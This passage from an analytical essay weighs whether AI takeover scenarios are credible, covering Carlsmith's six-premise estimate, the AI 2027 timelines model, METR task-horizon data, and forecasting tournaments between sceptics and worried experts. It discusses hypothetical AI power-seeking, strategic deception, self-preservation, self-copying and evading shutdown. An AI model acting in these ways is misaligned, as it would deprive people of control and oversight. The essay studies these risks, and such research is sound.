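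Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, gives a better version in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026). He thinks a "permanent underclass" can't last as long as democracy does. He argues that few politicians in either American party are strict believers in free markets, dislike of AI unites voters on both sides, and a government whose voters are suffering will have to do something. He is much less sure that democracy will last, because AI officials wouldn't leak, resign or blow the whistle if a government told them to go after its opponents. Barak is worried about people abusing power, but his concern rests on the same change that Kulveit and colleagues expect, in which the state stops depending on human staff.

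The August 2025 notes add that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, so most of the work can wait. Barak gives a reason to doubt this when discussing whether a pause in AI development would help society adapt. Governments reacted to COVID-19 within weeks and to climate change over decades, and he fears AI may be more like climate change, "gradual until it is not".

### Which of Barak's routes are gradual?

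Barak describes five overlapping ways in which AI could go very badly. Catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, would be sudden. A shift of world power towards authoritarian countries would probably be gradual. He thinks a few people could also end up with most of the power, either through the growth of an underclass, which would probably be gradual, or through a slide from democracy into authoritarian rule, which could happen slowly or quickly. The fifth is loss of control to AI. Here he finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the story of Sable, because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability. He considers loss of control less likely than he would have a few years ago, because current models misbehave in ways related to their task and he sees little sign that they secretly pursue long-term goals. That is some evidence that systems like those in Christiano's bang won't arise,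 though Barak accepts that more capable models might be different.

If things do go badly, he guesses it will be through what he calls a "hot mess", with many causes and no single one to blame. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, a terrorist group uses it in an attack, and the American government restricts the best models to laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme of its own. Then one side thinks it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. The build-up is gradual, but it ends with the start of a war between two countries, neither of which is run by an AI.

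### Can a gradual story end in extinction?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment separately from extinction. To count as permanently disempowered, people must lose both their influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic means of getting it back. More automation doesn't show that either has happened. Both could happen while people remain numerous and well off.

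The claim that the loss of control is permanent is especially hard to support in Christiano's whimper scenario. If nobody can point to the moment when control is lost, it is hard to show that it has been lost for good, and a believer can explain away prosperity as a symptom of the loss. A critic of diamondoid bacteria can at least check the chemistry, but it is harder to say what a critic of the whimper should check. Some of the scenario's credibility therefore comes from its vagueness about when anything happens.

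A gradual story needs another step to reach extinction. In Critch's story, companies exhaust the resources people need to live. Oxygen is the least convincing of these. Industry would have to consume it roughly 80 times as fast as burning fossil fuels does now to use up a quarter of the supply in a century, and people at sea level would then breathe about as much oxygen as people in Mexico City do today. Land and water are more worrying. Companies in an economy that doubled every year or two could outbid people for both, if people had little money left and no government was willing to reserve land or water for them. But then the story depends on the very fast growth that gradual stories were supposed to avoid, or on people staying powerless for far longer than 20 years.

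Kulveit and colleagues at one point compare disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm. That prospect is horrible, but the comparison doesn't suggest extinction, because more than a billion cattle are alive today.

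## Do numerical forecasts make the steps more credible?

Numerical forecasts can show which step of a takeover story people disagree about, but they haven't yet made that step much more credible. A forecaster who gives the step a 40% chance has told us how strongly they believe in it, but a critic will still want to know how it would happen. The best-known forecasting model in this debate estimates when AI will become very capable, not how likely the step is.

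### Six premises multiplied together

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands how gaining power would help it (65%).
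2. People have strong incentives to build such systems (80%).
3. It is much harder to build one that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build one that will, but that still looks attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems people use do seek power, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly everyone (40%).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly that humanity loses most of the value its future could have had (95%).

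The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%.

The disputed step is in the fifth premise. The first four could come true in a world that people still run, since the damage they require, $1 trillion, is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The fifth has to cover everything critics call magic, including the factories, the armies and the survivors. Carlsmith discusses mechanisms earlier in the report but doesn't calculate his 40% estimate for this premise from them. He explains it by saying that a trillion dollars of damage needn't lead to total disempowerment, but that by then "things are looking dire" and the world might not get its act together. That is a sensible judgement about how people respond to disasters, but it won't help a reader who can't see how the AI would win.

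Suppose a sceptic and a believer both accept the other five numbers, but the sceptic gives the fifth premise 2% and the believer gives it 95%. The sceptic's total falls to about 0.26%, or one in 390, while the believer's rises to 12%, almost 50 times as high. Even certainty about the fifth premise would raise the total only to 13%, so changing this number alone can bring the estimate close to zero but can't do much more than double it.

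In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without giving new values for the premises. If only the fifth had changed, it must have risen from 40% to at least 78%. But the same increase in the third premise, an engineering claim that also started at 40%, would have had the same effect on the total. Readers therefore can't tell from the doubled total whether Carlsmith now finds takeover easier to believe or safe AI harder to build.

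Carlsmith was cautious about his figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also suspected that visions of the future this specific usually turn out wrong.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Carlsmith's employer, Open Philanthropy, asked other people to review the argument and give their own probabilities. According to *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate was 0.00002%, or one in five million. One reader "guffawed" at this. Another replied that tiny probabilities aren't wrong in principle, because anyone who considers millions of distinct possibilities has to give some of them very low probabilities. Thorstad's estimate also takes less extreme scepticism than it seems to, since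 six premises at about 8% each would produce it, and few people would find 8% absurd for any one of them.

Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, reached 30%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked the same questions of 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of forecasting questions that resolve within a few years. The table gives their median for each premise.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lifland |
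|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such AI | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3. Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| 4. Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| 5. AI disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 30% |

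The superforecasters thought it quite likely that people will build dangerous AI, but they mostly expected people to stop it. Their medians for Carlsmith's first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%. For the last three, theirs multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%. If they had used his values for the last three, their overall probability would have been about 10%, twice his.

Their 40% for the last premise reflects a different kind of disagreement. It implies that if AI permanently disempowered nearly everyone, this would ruin humanity's future less than half the time. That judgment depends partly on a person's values, and evidence about nanomachines or robot factories wouldn't change it.

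Carlsmith didn't move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much a good record on short-term questions should count on a question that runs to 2070. That doubt is reasonable, but it applies just as much to his own estimate.

### Does splitting the argument lower the answer?

When the superforecasters gave a probability for the whole argument, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. Part of that gap may arise because the product of a group's medians isn't generally the median of its members' products. But Ben Garfinkel found a similar gap in his own estimates. His probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.4%, and he wrote in a comment on the reviews that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent.

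Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy", and Carlsmith listed three ways it could happen. One is that people may fail to imagine that the earlier premises are true. The fifth premise, for example, assumes a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and nobody has fixed the problem. A reader who pictures today's chatbots instead might give it 10%. If the reader would have given 40% after picturing the damaged world, the mistake cuts the overall estimate from 5% to 1.3%.

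People may also be reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so every extra premise lowers the overall probability. One commenter imagined adding premises such as "the universe hasn't suddenly collapsed". Ten of these at 99% each would lower any estimate by about a tenth.

Third, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treated the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and considered adding a percentage point or two.

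He also pointed out that using fewer premises can hide how much has to happen. His own three-premise version used 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is close to the longer version's result, but the match is a weak check because he deliberately kept the two consistent. The short version also combines the trillion dollars of damage, the disempowerment and the catastrophe into a single 20% estimate, so a critic would have trouble finding the leap. A better check would give the two versions to separate groups of people, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their question about an invasion of Poland.

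Their experiments complicate the charge of bias. If people overrate a detailed story when they judge it whole and underrate it when they judge its stages, then the direct guess isn't a reliable standard for correcting the product of the stage probabilities, and Garfinkel's estimate of a couple of percent may have been too high.

Lifland also thought the six premises lead readers to ask whether some particular AI will disempower humanity, when safety requires that no developer ever releases one that does. He preferred to ask how likely the world is to reach a "win condition", a position, as in a board game, from which winning is fairly secure. Carlsmith replied that a full version of this would also have to cover human misuse of AI and every other catastrophe. But Lifland's narrower point holds, because the number of developers matters and is easy to forget when reading a list that seems to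 be about one system.

### Trees instead of chains

Engineers use fault trees to map alternative routes to an accident. They put the accident at the top and its possible causes below, so one diagram can show both conjunctive steps, which must all happen, and disjunctive steps, any one of which is enough. Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied this method to catastrophe from superintelligence in 2016, and Kaj Sotala argued similarly for disjunctive scenarios in 2018.

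Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, draws on both to list what a very fast takeover would need. Someone must first create a superintelligence. It must either already know enough to gain catastrophic control or learn enough within a couple of weeks. It must then quickly turn that knowledge into control, the control must be enough for a catastrophe, and the AI must misuse it at once.

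If there is a 10% chance that the AI already knows enough, and a 5% chance that it learns fast enough if it doesn't, the combined chance is 14.5%. A critic who thinks that experiments with nanomachines take years can set the 5% to zero, which still leaves 10%. In a story where the AI's only route was inventing new technology, the same objection would reduce the total to zero. But Luuk's diagram has no alternative to turning knowledge into control quickly, so a critic who gives that step a 1% chance reduces the total a hundredfold, however much the AI knows.

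Luuk also tries to calculate how much intelligence would speed up discovery. In the model, an agent chooses which idea to test next. With probability β (its intelligence) it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r of the ideas are useful. Its chance of picking a useful idea is β + (1 − β)r. If one agent has a β of 0.9, another has 0.1, and a tenth of the ideas are useful, their chances are 91% and 19%, so the more intelligent agent finds useful ideas 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, this ratio rises toward a limit of 0.9 divided by 0.1, or nine.

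In the simulations, every test takes the same time whoever runs it. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and physical, but only 9.4 when they were quick and digital. This is titotal's argument about nanotechnology in mathematical form. It is hard to dispute that a superintelligence would still have to wait for its experiments.

The limit of nine is much less informative, because it follows directly from the two values of β. If the less intelligent agent has a β of 0.009, the limit is 100, and in one simulation the advantage reached 55. Nobody knows which value describes human scientists. The model also doesn't let the more intelligent agent invent a quicker test or learn more from each one, which is what Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to do. The formula therefore can't be used to determine whether a week is long enough, but it shows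 what the two sides would have to measure.

### The model behind AI 2027

The *AI 2027* scenario came with a forecast of when AI would write software better and faster than the best human programmers. One of its methods used the "time horizon" measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with 50% reliability. The forecasters projected the horizon forward from its current length and growth rate to the length they judged a superhuman coder would need, allowing for AI speeding up the research along the way.

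The forecast depended a good deal on the shape of the curve. In one version, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, ten take 33 months, twenty take 44, and an infinite number take 50. Ten doublings multiply the horizon by about a thousand, so an AI that started with a horizon a thousand times shorter would need twenty doublings instead of ten, and would reach the same horizon only 11 months later. If every doubling took five months, it would get there 50 months later.

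In a June 2025 critique, titotal objected that the forecasters had given little justification for this curve, and that it made their answer barely depend on how capable AI was at the start. titotal also found that the computer code differed in places from the written description. Lifland and Kokotajlo had discussed the critique with titotal before it was published. Lifland corrected some errors but defended the accelerating curve, arguing in part that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually bend upwards if such an AI is possible. That may be right, but the forecast depended on when the curve bends, which this argument doesn't establish.

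Some of the people who worked on the forecast doubted the date too. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote it, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. The model gave December 2028 with Lifland's inputs, but his own median was 2030 because he suspected the model contained mistakes nobody had found. He later said he was glad he had made that allowance.

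In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model. It centred on the arrival of the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median date was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Since an automated coder is slightly less capable than the superhuman coder of the earlier forecast, Lifland's expectations had moved later by more than a year.

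AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon moved the forecasts earlier again, putting Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thought that the time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, which would shorten the forecast by 15 months over ten doublings. He also cut the horizon an automated coder would need (measured at 80% success) from three years to one, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At four months a doubling, that removes about another six months. METR's data support the first change, but the second seems to rest more on a change in Kokotajlo's opinion, which the forecasting model then converted into a date.

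By August the forecasters had added a method based on how much AI speeds up programming. Kokotajlo guessed that AI had doubled programmers' speed, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a speed-up of about 20 times. The extra speed therefore had to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. But he regarded a current speed-up of 1.04 times as roughly the lowest plausible figure, and with that starting point the method gives spring 2030. Kokotajlo was struck that three different methods gave him nearly the same answer, but he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent checks would be.

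The largest change came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of that speedup below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs.

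All the forecasters now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. One of their methods, which kept the old model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. That method relies on the futures to which the model had given the lowest probability, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong.

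Outsiders can't easily judge the evidence behind the update. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The estimate may well be correct, but a sceptic who distrusted the earlier models has little new evidence to examine.

*AI 2027* at least made claims that could be graded. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. AI's contribution to research was one of the weakest results, at 17% of what they had predicted. By November, METR's estimate of that contribution for Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI research changed very quickly in those nine months or nobody can yet measure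 this contribution well, and probably both are true.

### How long a task can AI do?

METR's own measurements are easier to interpret. The original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated it in November with new tests of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

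Models did worse where success depends on judgement. In one test they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A takeover would require a lot of this kind of judgement, with no answer key, so a long time horizon on programming tasks doesn't mean an AI could run a conspiracy for that long.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) illustrates how noisy the numbers are. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Cotra predicted 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative.

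The writer Ramez Naam thinks the charts are badly misleading about real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The horizons implied by *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as the companies' own figures. Extrapolations from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

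A factor of 111 is 6.8 doublings, or a delay of a little over two years at one doubling every four months. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than the forecasts predict. If that is right, the gap will widen. The comparison is with messy work inside large companies, which is closer than a benchmark to what an AI would face in a takeover.

### A date is not a route to power

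All these forecasts concern when capable AI will arrive, which is only the first premise in Carlsmith's argument. Raising that premise from 65% to certainty would raise his overall probability from 5.1% to 7.9%. If the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment also replaced his 40%, the result would be about 1%. If Naam is right that the forecasts are two years early, Carlsmith's estimate hardly changes, because it runs to 2070.

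If superhuman researchers arrive in 2027, developers will have less time to learn how to control them and governments less time to prepare, which should make the later premises more likely, but that needs a separate argument. A model of programming speed doesn't show that an AI could obtain a robot factory, and readers who see precise dates at the start of *AI 2027* may find its account of 2028 more credible than those dates justify.

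### Turning stories into checklists

Other projects have tried to identify claims that evidence can test. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restated Carlsmith's premises as separate claims about whether AI systems know what they are, whether they seek power, and whether power-seeking would disempower people. Evidence about present models bears fairly directly on the first two claims but only indirectly on the third.

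TakeOverBench attaches a list of dangerous capabilities to each of its takeover stories and plots progress on them over time. It doesn't try to predict how a takeover would unfold, but it claims that such stories "become possible" once AIs have the listed capabilities. The lists help readers follow the early steps by showing which capabilities are still missing. However, the claim assumes the disputed step, that an AI with these capabilities could take over. A critic could still say that an AI with every listed capability at its maximum would lose to people who control the electricity.

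*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful list so far, and it grades the quality of the evidence. It examines 19 studies of eight properties that an uncontrollable AI might need, including deception, self-preservation, persuasion and the ability to copy itself. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property, whether it covered all of it, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. A study that clearly failed on any of these counted as "speculative".

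In October 2026, the researchers judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, a grade they stress describes the evidence and is not a probability. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments, though some of the models may only have been following patterns in artificial prompts. The two studies of self-copying had conflicting results. The evidence was slightly against situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running), but the grade could move from "highly implausible" to "weakly plausible" depending on how strictly the researchers scored it.

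No study did well on whether its results would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues think this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI can escape human control would be irresponsible. The studies cover only models released up to mid-2025, so weak evidence about those models gives little reassurance about later ones.

None of the eight properties concerns factories, weapons or supply chains. Persuasion comes closest, since an AI could use it to get people to provide them. Uuk and colleagues didn't model how the properties would combine, and they left out the gradual handovers that Christiano and Kulveit describe. Even if an AI had all eight properties, all of Carlsmith's fifth premise would still need to be shown.

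### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of AI causing human extinction are too unreliable to inform policy. They see three ways to justify such a number. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction and no past events are similar enough. The second is to calculate from a well-tested theory, as physicists do, but no such theory exists for AI extinction risk. The third is subjective judgement, and they say that putting a percentage on a hunch makes it look more like knowledge than it is.

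Forecasters can defend subjective judgement by pointing to their records. A superforecaster whose 5% predictions come true about one time in twenty has earned some trust. But that record comes from kinds of questions that resolve often, unlike takeover. If no takeover has happened by 2070, the person who said 5% and the person who said one in five million can both claim to have been right.

Carlsmith had already given much of the reply. He sympathised with people who distrust all forecasts decades ahead, but he thought we can do better than refusing to guess, because whatever we do about the future is a bet on it. He also preferred numbers to phrases like "significant risk", since a number lets other people say exactly where they disagree. The superforecasters' answers support this. If they had only called the risk "low" and he had only called it "disturbing", nobody would have known that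 they were more worried than he was about the first three premises.

That is a good defence of using probabilities in an argument, but a weaker defence of using them to set policy. Suppose a government could halve the risk by delaying new AI models for several years. On Carlsmith's original estimate, the delay would lower the probability of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points, which would justify enormous sacrifices. On Thorstad's, it would lower the probability by one in ten million, and the delay would almost certainly do more harm than good. A minister choosing between the estimates has no track record to consult, and averaging them would give roughly half of Carlsmith's number.

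Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible, such as better security at AI companies. But a government that adopts only such policies will never accept a delay that requires major sacrifices, so it will act as if it had decided the risk was small.

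## Did the responses reduce resistance or move it to another step?

The responses seem to have changed what people argue about more than how likely they think a takeover is. Forecasters who spent months on the arguments barely changed their estimates. In the public debate of autumn 2026, critics said little about nanomachines and talked more about armies, motives and the interests of the people giving the warnings.

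A change in the objections could have three explanations. The same critics might have become less doubtful. They might have replaced one objection with another and remained just as doubtful. Or the earlier critics might have stopped commenting while new ones raised their own objections. Telling these apart would require records of what the same people thought at different times, which are rare.

We would also need each person's overall estimate, because critics can talk about one step while their view of the whole story changes. Suppose a critic gives AI a 10% chance of becoming capable enough for a takeover and a 5% chance of then gaining physical power, for a total of 0.5%. Events then persuade the critic to raise the first estimate to 90%. The critic will naturally start talking about the second step, but if that estimate is still 5%, the total should rise to 4.5%. A critic who still gives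 a total of 0.5% must have lowered the second estimate to about 0.6%, and should be able to explain why.

### How far did forecasters move?

The best records come from two projects in which people had to state their estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. The organisers gave them incentives to forecast accurately and explain their forecasts persuasively. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. The participants exchanged millions of words, but Karger and colleagues (2023) found in *Forecasting existential risks* that their beliefs hardly converged and that they disagreed most about AI.

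Scott Alexander offered one explanation in *The Extinction Tournament*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thought many participants were new to the arguments about AI and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also considering a dozen other questions.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this explanation in a second project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics were also given reading, including a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere.

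The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. An AI that ruled over billions of living people wouldn't count. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even that small movement had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had moved some probability from catastrophe to takeover, so the lower estimate didn't reflect less worry about losing control. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

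Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result well, since each side could state most of the other's arguments. But when the sceptics summarised the worried group's case, they left out the first point on that group's own list, that human survival would require many things to go right. A reader pointed out this omission in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Sceptics were multiplying the probabilities of the steps to extinction, while some of the worried participants were doing the same for survival. Either method produces a small number, so multiplying can't settle which outcome people should expect by default.

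The sceptics' reading list provides weak evidence about whether ordinary mechanisms reduce resistance. It included essays by Karnofsky, who also made the argument about 300 million AI copies, which uses no exotic technology. If these sceptics had mainly been objecting to nanobots, his essays might have changed their views more than they did. But no comparison group read a different author, and people who sign up for a forecasting project may never have cared about nanobots.

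### Which steps did the sceptics doubt?

The sceptics expected AI to become very capable. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work by 2100. The worried group's median was 88%.

One question was whether AI would solve a famous mathematical problem, such as one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the worried group gave it 10%. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof appears to have met the condition in September 2026. Before this result, the sceptics' median estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't.

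That fits their other answers, which showed that they doubted what would happen after AI became highly capable. Someone who is already 90% sure that AI will reach that point can raise their overall estimate by only about a ninth if they become certain of it.

The gap between the groups depended heavily on the outcome. For existential catastrophe, the worried group's final median was nearly 170 times the sceptics'. For AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, it was 32 times as high (32% against 1%). Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes before 2100, which added the loss of half the population and a steep fall in how people rate their lives. For that wider set, the medians were 35% and 7.6%, less than five times apart.

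Much of the dispute was therefore about the last step, killing nearly everyone, and the sceptics' arguments included the difficulty of doing that. But the wider set of outcomes also covered harm from people misusing AI, and the sceptics gave a higher probability than the worried group to misuse making life much worse. The disagreement therefore narrowed partly because the wider set included outcomes that are not takeovers.

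Over the next thousand years the groups nearly agreed, giving the wider set of outcomes 30% and 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this its main point. The worried group put most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the centuries. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

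Most of these sceptics, then, objected to the story's speed rather than its possibility, though three of the eleven answered "never". They expected that many important tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that people would be reluctant to use powerful systems. But in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, and AI systems reached that standard in 2025. The superforecasters' ten-year error about mathematics doesn't show that the 2450 forecast about power is wrong, but it is a reason not to rely on that date.

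### What would have changed their minds?

The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates. The best one for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The worried group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics 1%. If an evaluator did reach that conclusion, the sceptics' median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%.

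Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Most of that change would come from the worried participant becoming less worried if the evaluators found nothing.

Different evidence mattered to each group. If most careful thinkers agreed on a theoretical solution to the problem of giving AI the right goals, the worried group's median would drop to 2%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.10%. The sceptics cared more about lethal technology and about AI being caught seeking power. Answering one group's main question may therefore have no effect on the other.

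Each group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would follow certain alignment researchers, and the sceptics would follow superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this probably reflected trust, since a respected colleague who changes position may have learned something. A takeover story could therefore matter even if it directly persuaded very few readers, as long as those few included people the group trusts.

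### What do people argue about in public?

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied a much larger group, but only through what its members said in interviews. They used language models to break down the arguments about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They then compared the optimists' arguments with the pessimists' and had the models find contradictory premises.

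Resolving some of the speakers' contradictions would also resolve others, so Koçak and colleagues separated out the root disagreements. Claims about causes made up 40% of these roots but only 29% of the premises in the arguments. Forecasts made up 26% of the roots and 11% of the premises, while current facts made up 19% of the roots and 39% of the premises. Differences over values accounted for 11% of the roots. The guests mostly agreed about what AI does today and that human extinction would be bad.

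They also found that, across all the AI topics they studied, speakers left about a third of their causal premises unstated, compared with 9% of their factual ones. A magic step is an unexplained causal claim, and skipping causal steps seems common when people talk about AI, whatever they conclude.

The main arguments on the podcast were about capability and motive. Pessimists argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans, or that technology would advance faster than humans could oversee it. Optimists replied that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon, or that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous because it is designed, not evolved. Koçak and colleagues call the dispute "Design versus Emergence," a disagreement over whether AI's makers can anticipate and control what it does or whether it has abilities and failures they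 can't foresee.

This suggests that many public debates never reach the question of factories. It doesn't show whether the objections moved to another step, because the analysis combines eight years of interviews and compares different speakers. One host also chose the guests. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 arguments that the models extracted, but that review didn't cover the later decisions about which premises conflict.

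Nobody appears to have published the most direct test of this question. It would give randomly chosen readers the same takeover story with different mechanisms, such as mail-order proteins for some and robot factories for others. Before and after reading, they would estimate the probability of each step and of the whole story. If readers of the factory version gave the whole story a higher final probability than the other readers did, the ordinary mechanism would have reduced resistance. If they accepted the factories but lowered their estimate for another step, leaving the overall probability the same, the resistance would have moved to that step.

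### The argument of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. The next day on television, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable".

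These statements contained almost no story. They were testimony from people in a position to know what AI companies are building, and several critics responded by questioning those people's credibility. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026), the science writer Philip Ball complained that journalists had hardly asked where the claims came from and had assumed that the technology's makers must know best. He wrote that the real counter-argument was about the framing, not the probabilities, because the AI industry had been allowed to set the terms of debate.

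Ball's argument is a fair reply to an estimate given without supporting reasoning, because an engineer who understands language models has no special knowledge of how armies or supply chains would respond to one. But a story can be true even if an industry profits from it, so the argument gives readers reason to trust Hubinger's estimate less, but not to think takeover is impossible.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that the people warning of human extinction from AI were sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that he didn't believe machines were trying to take over or would be soon, and that superintelligence hadn't arrived but presumably would. He set those doubts aside and asked how motive and superintelligence together would lead to every human's death. He had never seen anyone who gives these warnings address that question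 "with nuance and sophistication". He considered Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt but still found it weak on this point.

Marcus was making almost the same magic-step objection eighteen years after the mail-order story. His version is narrower than it sounds because he was asking about extinction. A writer could accept all of it and still think AI might take permanent control.

Carl Franzen, a technology journalist, doubted the AI's motive instead. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), he argued that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that if he was wrong, people could fight back with other AIs. He did fear that people would use AI to harm each other. That fear is hard to reconcile with his first argument, because if people can train a powerful AI to kill, its intelligence doesn't guarantee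 that it will value human life.

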